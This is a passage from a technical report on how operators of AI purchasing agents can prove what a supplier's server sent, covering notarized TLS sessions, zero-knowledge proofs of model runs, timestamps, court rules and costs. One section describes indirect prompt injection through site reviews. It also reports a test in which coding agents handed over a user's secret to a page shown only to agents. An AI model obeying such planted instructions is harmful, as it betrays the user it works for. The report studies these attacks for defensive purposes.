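An operator can therefore run a notary for its own agent, which is fine for measuring speed but useless as evidence for anyone else. The AID contains the notary's public key, so others can see which notary was chosen, but not who holds the matching private key. The arbitrator in the laptop case would have to find out whether the contractor holds that key.

VET also covers only agents that use one language model and call tools in sequence. Many newer agents hand parts of a task to other agents that work in parallel. To check such a run, a verifier would have to establish which agent received which response and how the results were combined. Grigor and colleagues leave that to future work.

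## From a genuine response to what the agent read

A sound proof can establish that the supplier's server sent a quote of 712 dollars, but not that the agent's model read 712, because the software between the connection and the model trims, converts or discards much of what arrives. A dishonest operator can exploit this, but the software also loses text when nobody is cheating.

*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses in the search tools that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offer with their models. The researchers put unguessable codes on their own web pages and asked the models to repeat them. The server logs showed what each tool downloaded, and the answers showed what reached the model.

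OpenAI's tool downloaded files in all eight formats but then rejected four of the formats, including CSV spreadsheets and Word documents. It used the format label in the response header to decide, so it read 2 KB of text under one label and rejected the same text under another. xAI's tool downloaded whole pages but used only the first half megabyte. None of the three tools read text that a page adds by running JavaScript, or data that sites keep in script blocks.

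These tools run on the providers' machines, so an operator can't add a notary to the tools' connection to the supplier and can only notarize its own call to the model's API. Anthropic's replies include the text its tool retrieved and when it retrieved it, so a notarized reply would give the arbitrator Anthropic's account of what the supplier's site sent. The other services returned no retrieval time in the tests. An operator that expects disputes should therefore fetch quotes with its own software and notarize that connection.

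The operator's own software can lose text in the same ways. If it drops CSV files, a valid attestation may cover a price list that never reached the model.

### Matching the quote with the model's input

Because VET also notarizes the calls to the model, the arbitrator can compare the supplier's quote with what the software passed on. For this the operator has to reveal parts of both transcripts:

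- from the session with the supplier, the request and the price field with its name
- from the session with the model's provider, the passage that contains the tool's result and the label that ties it to the agent's call for a quote

The arbitrator can't just compare hashes, because each commitment contains its own random number. To keep the price hidden, the operator would have to prove in zero knowledge that the two committed passages contain the same text.

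The comparison is harder when the software changes the text. If the software shortens a 2 KB response to "712.00 USD", the arbitrator also needs the program that shortened it, and either the full response to run the program on or a proof that the program ran correctly.

A hidden prompt could also steer the model, so the strongest evidence is the whole request with only the API key removed. An operator with a secret trading strategy won't want to show that request.

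Agents that use a browser are even harder to check. A browser assembles a page from files that often come from several servers, and some models then work from a screenshot of the page, which no server sent. The best an operator can do may be to notarize the request that fetched the price and the call that sent the screenshot to the model. Because screenshots are large, notarizing that call with MPC-TLS is resource-intensive.

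### Proving what the model did with the quote

A notarized API call still depends on the provider's honesty. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider may run a cheaper model than it advertises or invent the results of tools it hosts. Its system produces one short proof for a whole run that covers both the model's computation and the origin of each tool result.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and earlier systems needed a separate proof for each token. zkAgent avoids this by using a property of the Transformer, the design behind most language models. The computation at each position in the text uses only that position and earlier ones. For the laptop order, the proof would work roughly like this:

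1. The prover puts the whole run into one transcript, with the instruction, the model's call for a quote, the supplier's answer and the model's order.
2. It runs the model over the transcript once. At every position, this gives the same prediction that the model made while it was writing.
3. It proves that this single pass was correct and that each token the model wrote follows from the prediction before it.
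4. For text that came from a tool, it adds a proof of origin. The supplier's quote needs a zkTLS proof. For a tool whose code is known, such as a calculator, a proof that the program ran correctly is enough.

The proof of origin would no longer match the transcript if someone changed the supplier's 712 to 612, and step 3 would fail if someone changed the model's order.

Proving a 512-token transcript from GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 0.40 seconds per token, or about three and a half minutes in all. Checking took 0.42 seconds. Wang and colleagues report that their system proves 767 times as fast as the best earlier one, *zkGPT*. *zkGPT* reports less than 25 seconds for one GPT-2 inference, which suggests a ratio of about 60, so the larger figure probably reflects longer text or different hardware. Wang and colleagues also proved a real run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds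 and checked it in 0.28 seconds.

Even the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is about 2,000 times the size of the image-recognition network that Grigor and colleagues cited as evidence that such proofs were too slow. But the largest GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters, while the Mistral models in VET's tests have 3 and 8 billion, and the leading commercial models are probably far larger. Long inputs are also a problem. The last call in VET's longest conversation sent 47 KB, very roughly 12,000 tokens. At 0.40 seconds per token, proving that much text would take 80 minutes, and GPT-2 can't process more than 1,024 tokens at once.

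Slow proving doesn't have to matter in a dispute, because the provider could generate the proof weeks later if it had kept the transcript and the model. Getting the provider to do so is harder, and the laptop buyer couldn't produce the proof alone, because that requires the model's parameters, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep secret for their main models. The zkTLS part still depends on an honest witness.

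Binding Agent ID, the identity system by Lin and colleagues, is a similar proposal, but it proves the execution of the operator's software instead of the model's. In each turn, the proof shows that a known program received a response, processed it correctly and updated the agent's state. An arbitrator with the program's source code could see exactly how it shortens a quote. The system treats the model's answer as outside data with a proof of origin, so the arbitrator still has to trust the provider to have run the right model.

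Each proof also checks the proof of the turn before, so nobody can reorder or replace turns within a run. Lin and colleagues tested three turns on an Apple M1 computer, and each took 38 to 40 seconds to prove. The proof was 737 KB after the first turn and grew by about 250 KB with each later turn. At those rates, a run of 32 turns would take about 21 minutes to prove and end with a proof of 8.5 MB. Lin and colleagues give no separate time for checking TLS data. Their TLS proof also has the weakness described at the start, so an operator with the session key can fabricate a response that passes.

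### Pages that mislead, and pages that only agents see

The model may read exactly what the server sent and still be misled. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence that would remain of the terms an agent accepted. An independent witness can provide evidence that a merchant displayed certain terms at a certain time to a certain kind of visitor, but not that the terms were true or that the merchant honored them. At the four large merchants they assessed in full, the only record of the displayed terms before a purchase was the agent's own.

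The text may also come from someone other than the supplier. A certificate identifies a domain, not the author of each sentence on its pages. A customer review on the supplier's site could state a false price or contain instructions meant for agents, an attack called indirect prompt injection. A proof of the whole page would show that the sentence appeared in a review, but someone who proved only the sentence could present it as the supplier's. An honest operator would want the full proof because it shows that the instruction was on the page and not in the operator's prompt. The arbitrator would need the site's records to find out who planted it.

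A site can also show agents a page that people never see. In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) tested this at the software company JFrog. The test site showed people ordinary technical documentation, but showed visitors it recognized as agents a page asking for a secret stored on the user's machine. The coding tool Cursor complied when running each of the three models Zychlinski tried, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The test used only one page on an internal website, and the models are now more than a year old.

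There is better evidence for the test's premise that sites can recognize agents. *FP-Agent* (Ethan Wang, 2026) distinguished seven browsing agents from people by their typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven.

Many shops already treat agents differently from people. Three of the four merchants that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues assessed blocked self-declared automated visitors from their offer pages. The same pages opened in an ordinary browser that an AI assistant operated with a person present. In a wider check of 555 merchant sites, 105 didn't let self-declared automated visitors read the home page. A site that can tell agents from people could also quote agents different prices, though refusing a visitor is not the same as deceiving one.

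Suppose the supplier's site shows 612 dollars to the agent and 712 to everyone else. When the arbitrator opens the page, it shows 712, and the supplier says that the agent made up the 612 price. A notarized session would prove that the supplier's server sent 612. This evidence may be impossible to get later, since the site may never show that page to a person.

The proof would not establish that the site singles out agents. To show that, the buyer needs a second notarized session from an ordinary browser at about the same time, and preferably several such pairs, because prices also vary by location, from minute to minute and in randomized tests. The browser sessions should use MPC-TLS, because a site might mistake a connection from a proxy or enclave in a data center for a bot's and show it the agents' page too.

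### Old sessions and hand-picked ones

An operator can present a genuine attestation from the wrong session. If the supplier quoted 612 dollars in January and 712 in March, the January attestation still passes every check in March. The arbitrator can detect the reuse by comparing the session time the notary recorded with the time of the order. The operator's own hash of a saved page wouldn't help because, as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out, a hash preserves what someone captured but doesn't show when they captured it.

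Content can be older than the session that delivered it, especially when it comes from a provider's search tool. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's tool reused a stored page for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic's and xAI's for a day or more, even for a different customer. When they asked for public figures that change every few seconds or minutes, the figures they got were typically about an hour old from OpenAI, eight hours old from xAI and eleven hours old from Anthropic. A model's answer notarized at noon could therefore contain a price from 1 a.m. Even after OpenAI's tool had fetched an updated page, about 60 percent of its answers still gave the old content.

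When the operator's software fetches the quote itself, a fresh random value can show that the session is recent. The finance department sends the agent a random number, and the agent includes it in a header of its request to the supplier, which most servers will ignore. A session that contains the number must have taken place after the department chose it. If no one can send the agent a number, it can use a public source, such as the random values that the US standards agency NIST publishes every minute. A timestamp on the finished attestation shows the latest time the session could have taken place. Together, the random value and timestamp can place a quote within a few minutes without relying on the notary's clock.

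None of this stops an operator from asking ten times and showing the lowest price, since it can put the same random number in all ten requests. To expose this, the operator has to commit to its calls in sequence. For each call it computes a hash of the new attestation *aₙ* and the previous hash:

*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ aₙ)*

It sends each new hash to the finance department immediately. If it later removes the fourth call, the fourth hash and all later ones change and no longer match the department's copies. A Merkle tree can serve the same purpose. A draft posted at the IETF (2026) uses one for a log of a model's computations and puts only the root in the agent's access token.

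The sequence includes only the calls that the operator enters. The operator could leave out nine queries, or keep several sequences and present the best one. The department can make this harder by allowing one sequence per order and requiring the operator to commit to each request before the agent sends it, so that the operator can't see the price before deciding whether to record the call. A query sent from another computer would still go unrecorded. Only the supplier's records could reveal it, and missing receipts have the same limits here as in Sello.

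### Keeping old attestations credible

An attestation is good evidence only as long as nobody can forge the notary's signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same change.

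The joint statement names no algorithms, so a company with stored attestations can't tell whether its notary's signatures are affected. If they are, someone who knew the method could forge and backdate quotes, as could someone who stole the notary's key.

As with a stolen key, the remedy is an independent timestamp, but the timestamp's own signature can weaken too. Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, set out a standard for renewing timestamps, designed for records that may have to last 30 years or more. For the laptop buyer it would work as follows:

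1. The buyer hashes all its attestations into a Merkle tree and sends the root to a timestamping authority.
2. The authority signs the root together with the time.
3. Before that signature method weakens, the buyer gets a new timestamp, made with a stronger method, that covers the old one.

An arbitrator can then work backwards from the newest timestamp, which shows that the previous one existed while its signature was still safe, and so on back to the attestation. One timestamp covers thousands of attestations, and the buyer can renew it without touching them.

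If the hash function weakens, the buyer has to hash all the original data again with a new one. With TLSNotary, that data should include the full transcript and the private file that opens the commitments, because a weak hash might let an operator find a different text that matches an old commitment.

Renewal also works for old quotes. IPTF advises notarizing long-lived data again, but a supplier can't be expected to repeat an old quote. The buyer has to renew in time, though, and Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret. If the notary's method turns out to be affected, the parties could argue for years about whether a timestamp from November 2026 was early enough. A buyer whose attestations may matter for a long time should get a post-quantum timestamp now.

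The newer methods can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production system, but it is a reason to get two timestamps that rely on unrelated mathematics.

A proxy verifier keeps a recording of the encrypted session. If the key exchange in that session becomes breakable, anyone who holds the recording can read the buyer's API key and every hidden field. Timestamps can't make that data secret again, so the verifier should delete the recording once it has signed the attestation.

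### How a US court might treat the evidence

Arbitrators usually have some freedom in what evidence they accept. US federal courts follow the Federal Rules of Evidence, and since December 2017 two of these rules have covered electronic records directly. Rule 902(13) lets a party submit a record from an electronic system with a written certification instead of a live witness. Rule 902(14) does the same for copies of digital data. Neither rule mentions notarized web sessions, so applying them here requires an analogy.

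Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* uses the contents of a website as the main example for Rule 902(13). Normally, a witness testifies that they typed in the address, looked at the page and made an accurate printout. A certification stating the same facts can replace this testimony. It must give the certifier's qualifications and describe the process in detail, and the other side must receive it early enough to challenge it.

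An agent may read a page that no person looked at, so the certification would have to rest on how the system works. Rule 902(13) allows this. According to Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money*, the rule combines the certification used for business records with an older rule on showing that a process produces accurate results. For the laptop quote, an engineer at the notary could explain how the two sides split the keys and what the notary signed, and a second expert could certify that the revealed price matches the attestation. The cryptographic signature alone would not satisfy the rule, which requires a qualified person to vouch for the process.

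The requirement is not strict, because the judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could find the record authentic. The jury then decides whether it is. The contractor might get its ordinary log admitted by certifying its own software. A notarized session would help more later, when the supplier argues that the contractor changed the price. Joseph suggests strengthening a certification with other signs of reliability, such as the page still being online or the owner having published the same text elsewhere. A quote sent once to a single buyer has neither, so an independent witness would carry more weight.

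Rule 902(14) helps less. Its usual method is to compare hash values, which shows that a copy matches the original file. If the operator forged the original, the hashes would still match.

Both rules settle only authenticity. The court can still exclude the record as irrelevant or as hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. The supplier's own quote would probably survive a hearsay objection, because courts generally admit a party's statements against that party. A customer review or a news article would be harder to use as proof of the facts it states.

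Selective disclosure could also cause trouble. Under Rule 106, when one side introduces part of a statement, the other can demand any other part that the court should in fairness consider. A buyer who shows only the price field may therefore have to reveal the fields around it, and can do so only if the software committed to them during the session.

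## Server cooperation, privacy and cost compared

An operator that wants evidence for a dispute has to decide beforehand how to collect it. The decision depends on what the supplier's server will do, who may see the data and how many calls the agent makes. This table compares the five approaches for a short call, such as the request for a laptop quote:

| Approach | What the server must do | Whom the arbitrator must trust | Who else learns what | Cost per call |
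|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC-TLS | Accept TLS 1.2 | The notary | The notary learns times and sizes | 30 MB, 3.6 s |
| Proxy | Accept connections from the verifier's address | The notary, and the network between it and the server | The notary learns times, sizes and the server's name | About 2 MB, 1.0 s |
| TEE | Accept connections from the enclave's address | The chip's maker, the enclave's host and its program | The enclave reads everything, including the API key | Up to 0.17 s extra |
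| Server signature | Sign its responses and keep old keys available | Whoever holds the supplier's signing key | Nobody outside the deal | Under 1.5 ms extra |
| Receipt (Sello) | Sign a receipt and publish it | The called service | The public learns which service answered which token, and when | 467 bytes, 0.45 ms extra |

The times for MPC-TLS and proxy mode cover a whole session on a fiber connection, while the other times are what each method adds to an ordinary call. The TEE figure comes from VET's calls to language models, and the signature figure comes from TLS-N.

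Signatures and receipts add almost no overhead, but suppliers have little reason to provide them. For most calls today, the practical options are therefore those in the first three rows.

### Sites that refuse agents

The first three approaches work with unmodified servers, but a site can still block the agent. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched that month, from shopping in its store. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had first asked Meta to remove the site from the assistant entirely. Muse users saw a message that an unauthorized agent's access violated the conditions they had agreed to, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (The News International, 2026).

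Amazon complained that Meta's Muse agent did not identify itself. Amazon's terms require agents to do so with a piece of text in their HTTP requests (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf*). Amazon also objected that Muse could open a customer's account pages and purchase history when the customer asked it to.

Amazon blocked Muse even though the agent didn't identify itself, so an operator shouldn't count on going unnoticed. The operator may do better to have its agent identify itself. The notarized request would then include the identifying text, and if the site later complained, the operator could prove that its agent had followed the rule.

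The way a site refuses also affects what the operator can prove. A notary can witness an error page like any other response, and the purchasing agent could use that evidence to show why it bought from a more expensive supplier. If the site drops the connection during the handshake, there is no session to notarize. A proxy verifier could confirm that the connection failed, but the site might have refused only the verifier's address.

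US law on such refusals is unsettled. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with a built-in shopping agent, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction on 4 August. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) explains that the court regarded the user, not Perplexity, as the one accessing Amazon's servers, partly because the connection ran through the user's own device. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

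This reasoning could affect which witness an operator chooses. With a proxy or TEE, a third party's server connects to the site in place of the agent's own machine, and the site's owner could argue that the third party is accessing its systems without permission. The Perplexity ruling doesn't settle that question. It also concerns only computer-access laws, so site owners can still sue under their terms of service or block agents by technical means.

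Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to keep old page versions and price histories so that they can show what they displayed, as distinct from what a customer's AI tool reported. These records are no stronger as evidence than the supplier's log in the laptop dispute, but a buyer with only its agent's log has no stronger evidence to counter them.

### Whether a server can detect MPC-TLS

When TLSNotary announced proxy mode, it claimed that a server cannot detect MPC-TLS because the connection comes from the prover's own device. In its FAQ, however, TLSNotary concedes that timing patterns might reveal the method. With about 40 rounds of messages at 15 milliseconds each, the server could wait an extra 0.6 seconds. A poor mobile connection can cause a similar delay, so one slow handshake is weak evidence of MPC-TLS, but hundreds from the same company would be easier to recognize.

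The client's first message is a more reliable clue. It lists the TLS versions, ciphers and extensions that the client supports, and the client has to send it unencrypted. *TLS fingerprinting, the handshake that reveals your true intent* (Andrews, 2026) describes how sites use this list. Chrome, Firefox and Python's `requests` library each send a different one. JA3, a method that Salesforce researchers published in 2017, hashes the list into a 32-character fingerprint. A site can compare the fingerprint with those of known automation tools and drop the connection before the client requests a page.

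Zyte, the scraping company that published Andrews's article, found such checks on 13.8 percent of the 11,100 most popular sites. Zyte profits from customers who need help with these barriers. Andrews considers the figure an undercount because anyone who runs a web server can set up a check without buying a recognizable product.

TLSNotary's client supports only TLS 1.2, while current browsers also offer TLS 1.3. The client can't imitate a browser by offering TLS 1.3 too, because the server would normally choose it and the session would fail. The request also looks unusual, because TLSNotary's instructions are to ask for an uncompressed response and have the server close the connection afterwards, and browsers normally do neither. A server can therefore tell a TLSNotary client from an ordinary browser, but it may not be able to tell it from other simple programs.

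This hardly matters for a supplier that issues API keys, since it expects programs to call. A site that admits only browsers would block most agents written in Python, with or without a notary. Agents that control a real browser are affected most, because they normally have a browser's fingerprint but lose it on notarized calls, which have to go through TLSNotary's own client.

A site can also shut out both of TLSNotary's modes, intentionally or not, by no longer accepting TLS 1.2.

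If a server refuses a client during the handshake, the connection fails without an explanation. By then an MPC-TLS prover has already uploaded its 30 MB. TLSNotary suggests retrying a failed request with an ordinary tool such as curl, but curl has a different fingerprint, so the retry may succeed on a site that blocks TLSNotary's client.

Proxies also face limits on how many requests a visitor can make, which a busy verifier would soon reach. Andrews reports that 78.1 percent of sites with fingerprint checks set such limits, compared with 13.2 percent of other sites.

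### What each party learns

An MPC-TLS notary learns little from the time and size of a single session. But a notary that works for all of a company's agents also knows who its customer is, and could notice a surge in purchasing without reading any quotes. In proxy mode, the notary also knows the server's name, so it could list the company's suppliers and count how often the agents contact each one.

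A TEE proxy has access to the full text. Grigor and colleagues point out that keeping data secret can be harder for an enclave than running the right program, because an attacker may read data through a side channel without changing anything.

People who receive the evidence later see the server's domain, the time and whatever the prover chose to reveal. TLSNotary's *Configuration* shows that the software reveals no text by default, so the operator has to select each part. But the operator can't control what happens to a part after revealing it. An attestation convinces anyone who trusts the notary, even if it has been passed on many times. If the arbitrator's files leaked, the supplier's other customers could be sure that the buyer had received a price of 612 dollars, whereas they couldn't be sure from a leaked log.

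A quote signed by the supplier carries the same risk, but a proof made only for the finance department doesn't, because it convinces nobody else. A company that needs to check its contractor but doesn't expect to go to arbitration gets better privacy by running the verifier itself.

The server receives the same request as in an ordinary call, except that with a proxy or TEE it comes from the witness's network address instead of the agent's. This hides the agent's location but may reveal that somebody is collecting evidence. An agent that asks for a signed response reveals this openly. A dishonest site could then behave well in witnessed sessions and quote different prices to other visitors.

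With Sello, the service also receives the owner's public encryption key inside the authorization token. If a company uses the same key for all its agents, two services that compare tokens can tell that the agents have the same owner.

Sello's public log also lets outsiders count the calls made with one token. The owner could limit this by issuing a new token for each task, but would then have to keep every token to find the receipts.

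The length of a receipt may also reveal to an outsider whether the call succeeded. In the tests that *Notarized Agents* reports, the encrypted part takes 282 bytes, which is exactly the 234-byte body plus a 32-byte one-time key and a 16-byte authentication tag, leaving no room for padding. The body records the outcome as "success", "error" or "denied", so if the other fields keep the same length, the outcome changes the receipt's length by a byte or two. Padding every receipt to a common length would prevent this.

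### Other people's data in the evidence

Pages that agents read often contain information about people who aren't involved in any dispute. A quote may include a sales representative's name and phone number, a product page may show reviewers' names, and a purchase history like the ones Muse can open may include gift recipients' addresses. An operator that saves every response in case of a dispute collects a lot of this data.

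Data-protection laws limit this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. Its right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims, which could cover a quote already in dispute but is a weaker justification for keeping hundreds of thousands of responses that will probably never matter.

With TLSNotary, the operator can delete part of a response and still prove the rest. For example, if the software committed to each field separately, the operator can erase a reviewer's name and the secret number in its commitment, keep only the hash, and still prove the price. But the operator can then never reveal the name if the arbitrator asks for more context. It also loses the full transcript, which it would need if the hash function weakened.

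If the operator deletes even one name from a signed HTTP response, nobody can use the signature to check the price. The supplier could help by leaving personal data out of the quotes it signs. Sello's receipts contain no text with personal data, but the company must also keep the original responses, which do.

### A fleet of 1,000 agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each make 200 calls a day, for a daily total of 200,000. For simplicity, assume that every call sends 1 KB and receives 2 KB, uses its own session with one notary, and succeeds the first time. Also assume that each agent has a fiber connection and a computer as fast as the 16-core desktop in TLSNotary's tests.

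At 30 MB per call, MPC-TLS would upload 6 TB a day. That averages about 560 megabits per second over 24 hours, or about 1.7 gigabits per second if the agents worked only eight hours a day. At 5 cents per gigabyte, the traffic would cost the company 300 dollars a day, or 0.15 cents per call. That cost is trivial for evidence about an order worth 24,480 dollars, but wasted on most routine calls.

The company would also need a notary willing to receive 6 TB a day. TLSNotary's public notary no longer exists. TLSNotary also lets each verifier cap the data it will handle in a session, so that a prover can't make it do unlimited work. A commercial notary would presumably charge for this much capacity.

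TLSNotary calls the data use of proxy mode low without giving a figure, but its benchmarks allow a rough estimate. It reports that a proxy session takes about 4 seconds at 5 megabits per second and about 1 second at 1 gigabit per second. In the 3 extra seconds, the slower connection can carry just under 2 MB. The same calculation for MPC-TLS gives 32 MB, close to the 30 MB that TLSNotary states. At just under 2 MB per session, the fleet would exchange very roughly 0.4 TB a day in proxy mode.

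A day's Sello receipts would take up 93 MB. Creating them would take the called services 90 seconds of processor time, and checking them would take the company another 56 seconds. These figures exclude the time to send receipts to the log, and they apply only if every service issues receipts, which none did in 2026. To use the hashes, the company would also have to store about 400 MB of responses a day.

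| Daily total | All 200,000 calls | 1 percent (2,000 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| MPC-TLS, data uploaded | 6 TB | 60 GB |
| MPC-TLS, session time | 200 hours | 2 hours |
| Proxy mode, data exchanged | About 0.4 TB | About 4 GB |
| Proxy mode, session time | 56 hours | 33 minutes |
| Receipts, size | 93 MB | 0.9 MB |
| Receipts, processor time to create | 90 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

Because the agents work in parallel, the actual delay is shorter than the total session times. Each agent would spend 12 minutes a day in MPC-TLS sessions, at 3.6 seconds per call, compared with a little over 3 minutes in proxy mode. Based on VET's tests, a TEE proxy would add at most about 34 seconds a day per agent.

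The assumption of short requests matters most, because calls to a language model can be far longer. If one call in ten sent 47 KB, like the last call in VET's longest test, each of those calls would need about 495 MB of upload. These 20,000 calls alone would upload 9.9 TB, more than the 6 TB for a full day of short calls.

### Choosing which calls to notarize

Notarizing 1 percent of the calls, or two per agent per day, would cut the upload to 60 GB. But it's hard to choose which two, because nobody can add a witness after a session ends. The agent's software has to decide before it sends the request, when it hasn't received the price and can't predict whether anyone will dispute it.

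This also makes random checks much weaker than in ordinary auditing. A tax office can choose which returns to audit after people have filed them, so anyone who cheats risks being caught. But the contractor that operates the purchasing agent takes part in each notarized session, so it knows which calls have a witness and can falsify only the others.

The company should decide which calls must be notarized, because a contractor that could choose might notarize only the calls that made it look good. The rule should depend on something the company can check. For example, it could require a notarized quote for every order above 1,000 dollars. The finance department already sees the supplier's invoices, so it can match each one with an attestation. Such an order without an attestation breaks the rule, whatever the contractor's log contains.

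When an agent collects quotes, it can wait until it has chosen a supplier before using a notary. For example, it can compare prices from ten suppliers with ordinary calls, pick the cheapest, and then ask that supplier again in a notarized session. The agent must base its order on the second answer, because the price may have changed and only the second answer is notarized. This way, only one of the eleven calls needs a notary.

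Some responses come only once. An agent can't place the same order again to get a better record of the confirmation, so it has to notarize such calls the first time. It also has to set the size limits correctly. Before the connection opens, TLSNotary requires one maximum for the data sent and another for the data received, and it aborts the session if either is exceeded. If a confirmation is longer than expected, the session might fail after the supplier has accepted the order for 40 laptops, leaving the company owing the money with no proof of the terms.

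Because sending capacity adds a lot of overhead, the operator should keep the sending limit close to the actual size of the request. If the agent can wait until the connection closes to read the confirmation, a generous receiving limit adds little overhead and leaves room for a long one.

A proxy could in principle make the choice easier, because it has to be present during the call but the computationally demanding proof about the contents can come afterwards. A verifier could record all 200,000 daily sessions, sign a hash of each recording, and ask for a proof only if a dispute arose. If a short session takes 8 KB, including its handshake, a day's recordings would need 1.6 GB. TLSNotary's software doesn't work this way, since it prepares the proof before the session and completes it immediately afterwards. The operator would also have to keep the session keys safe for as long as a dispute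 was possible, and the verifier would have to keep encrypted recordings that it should otherwise delete.
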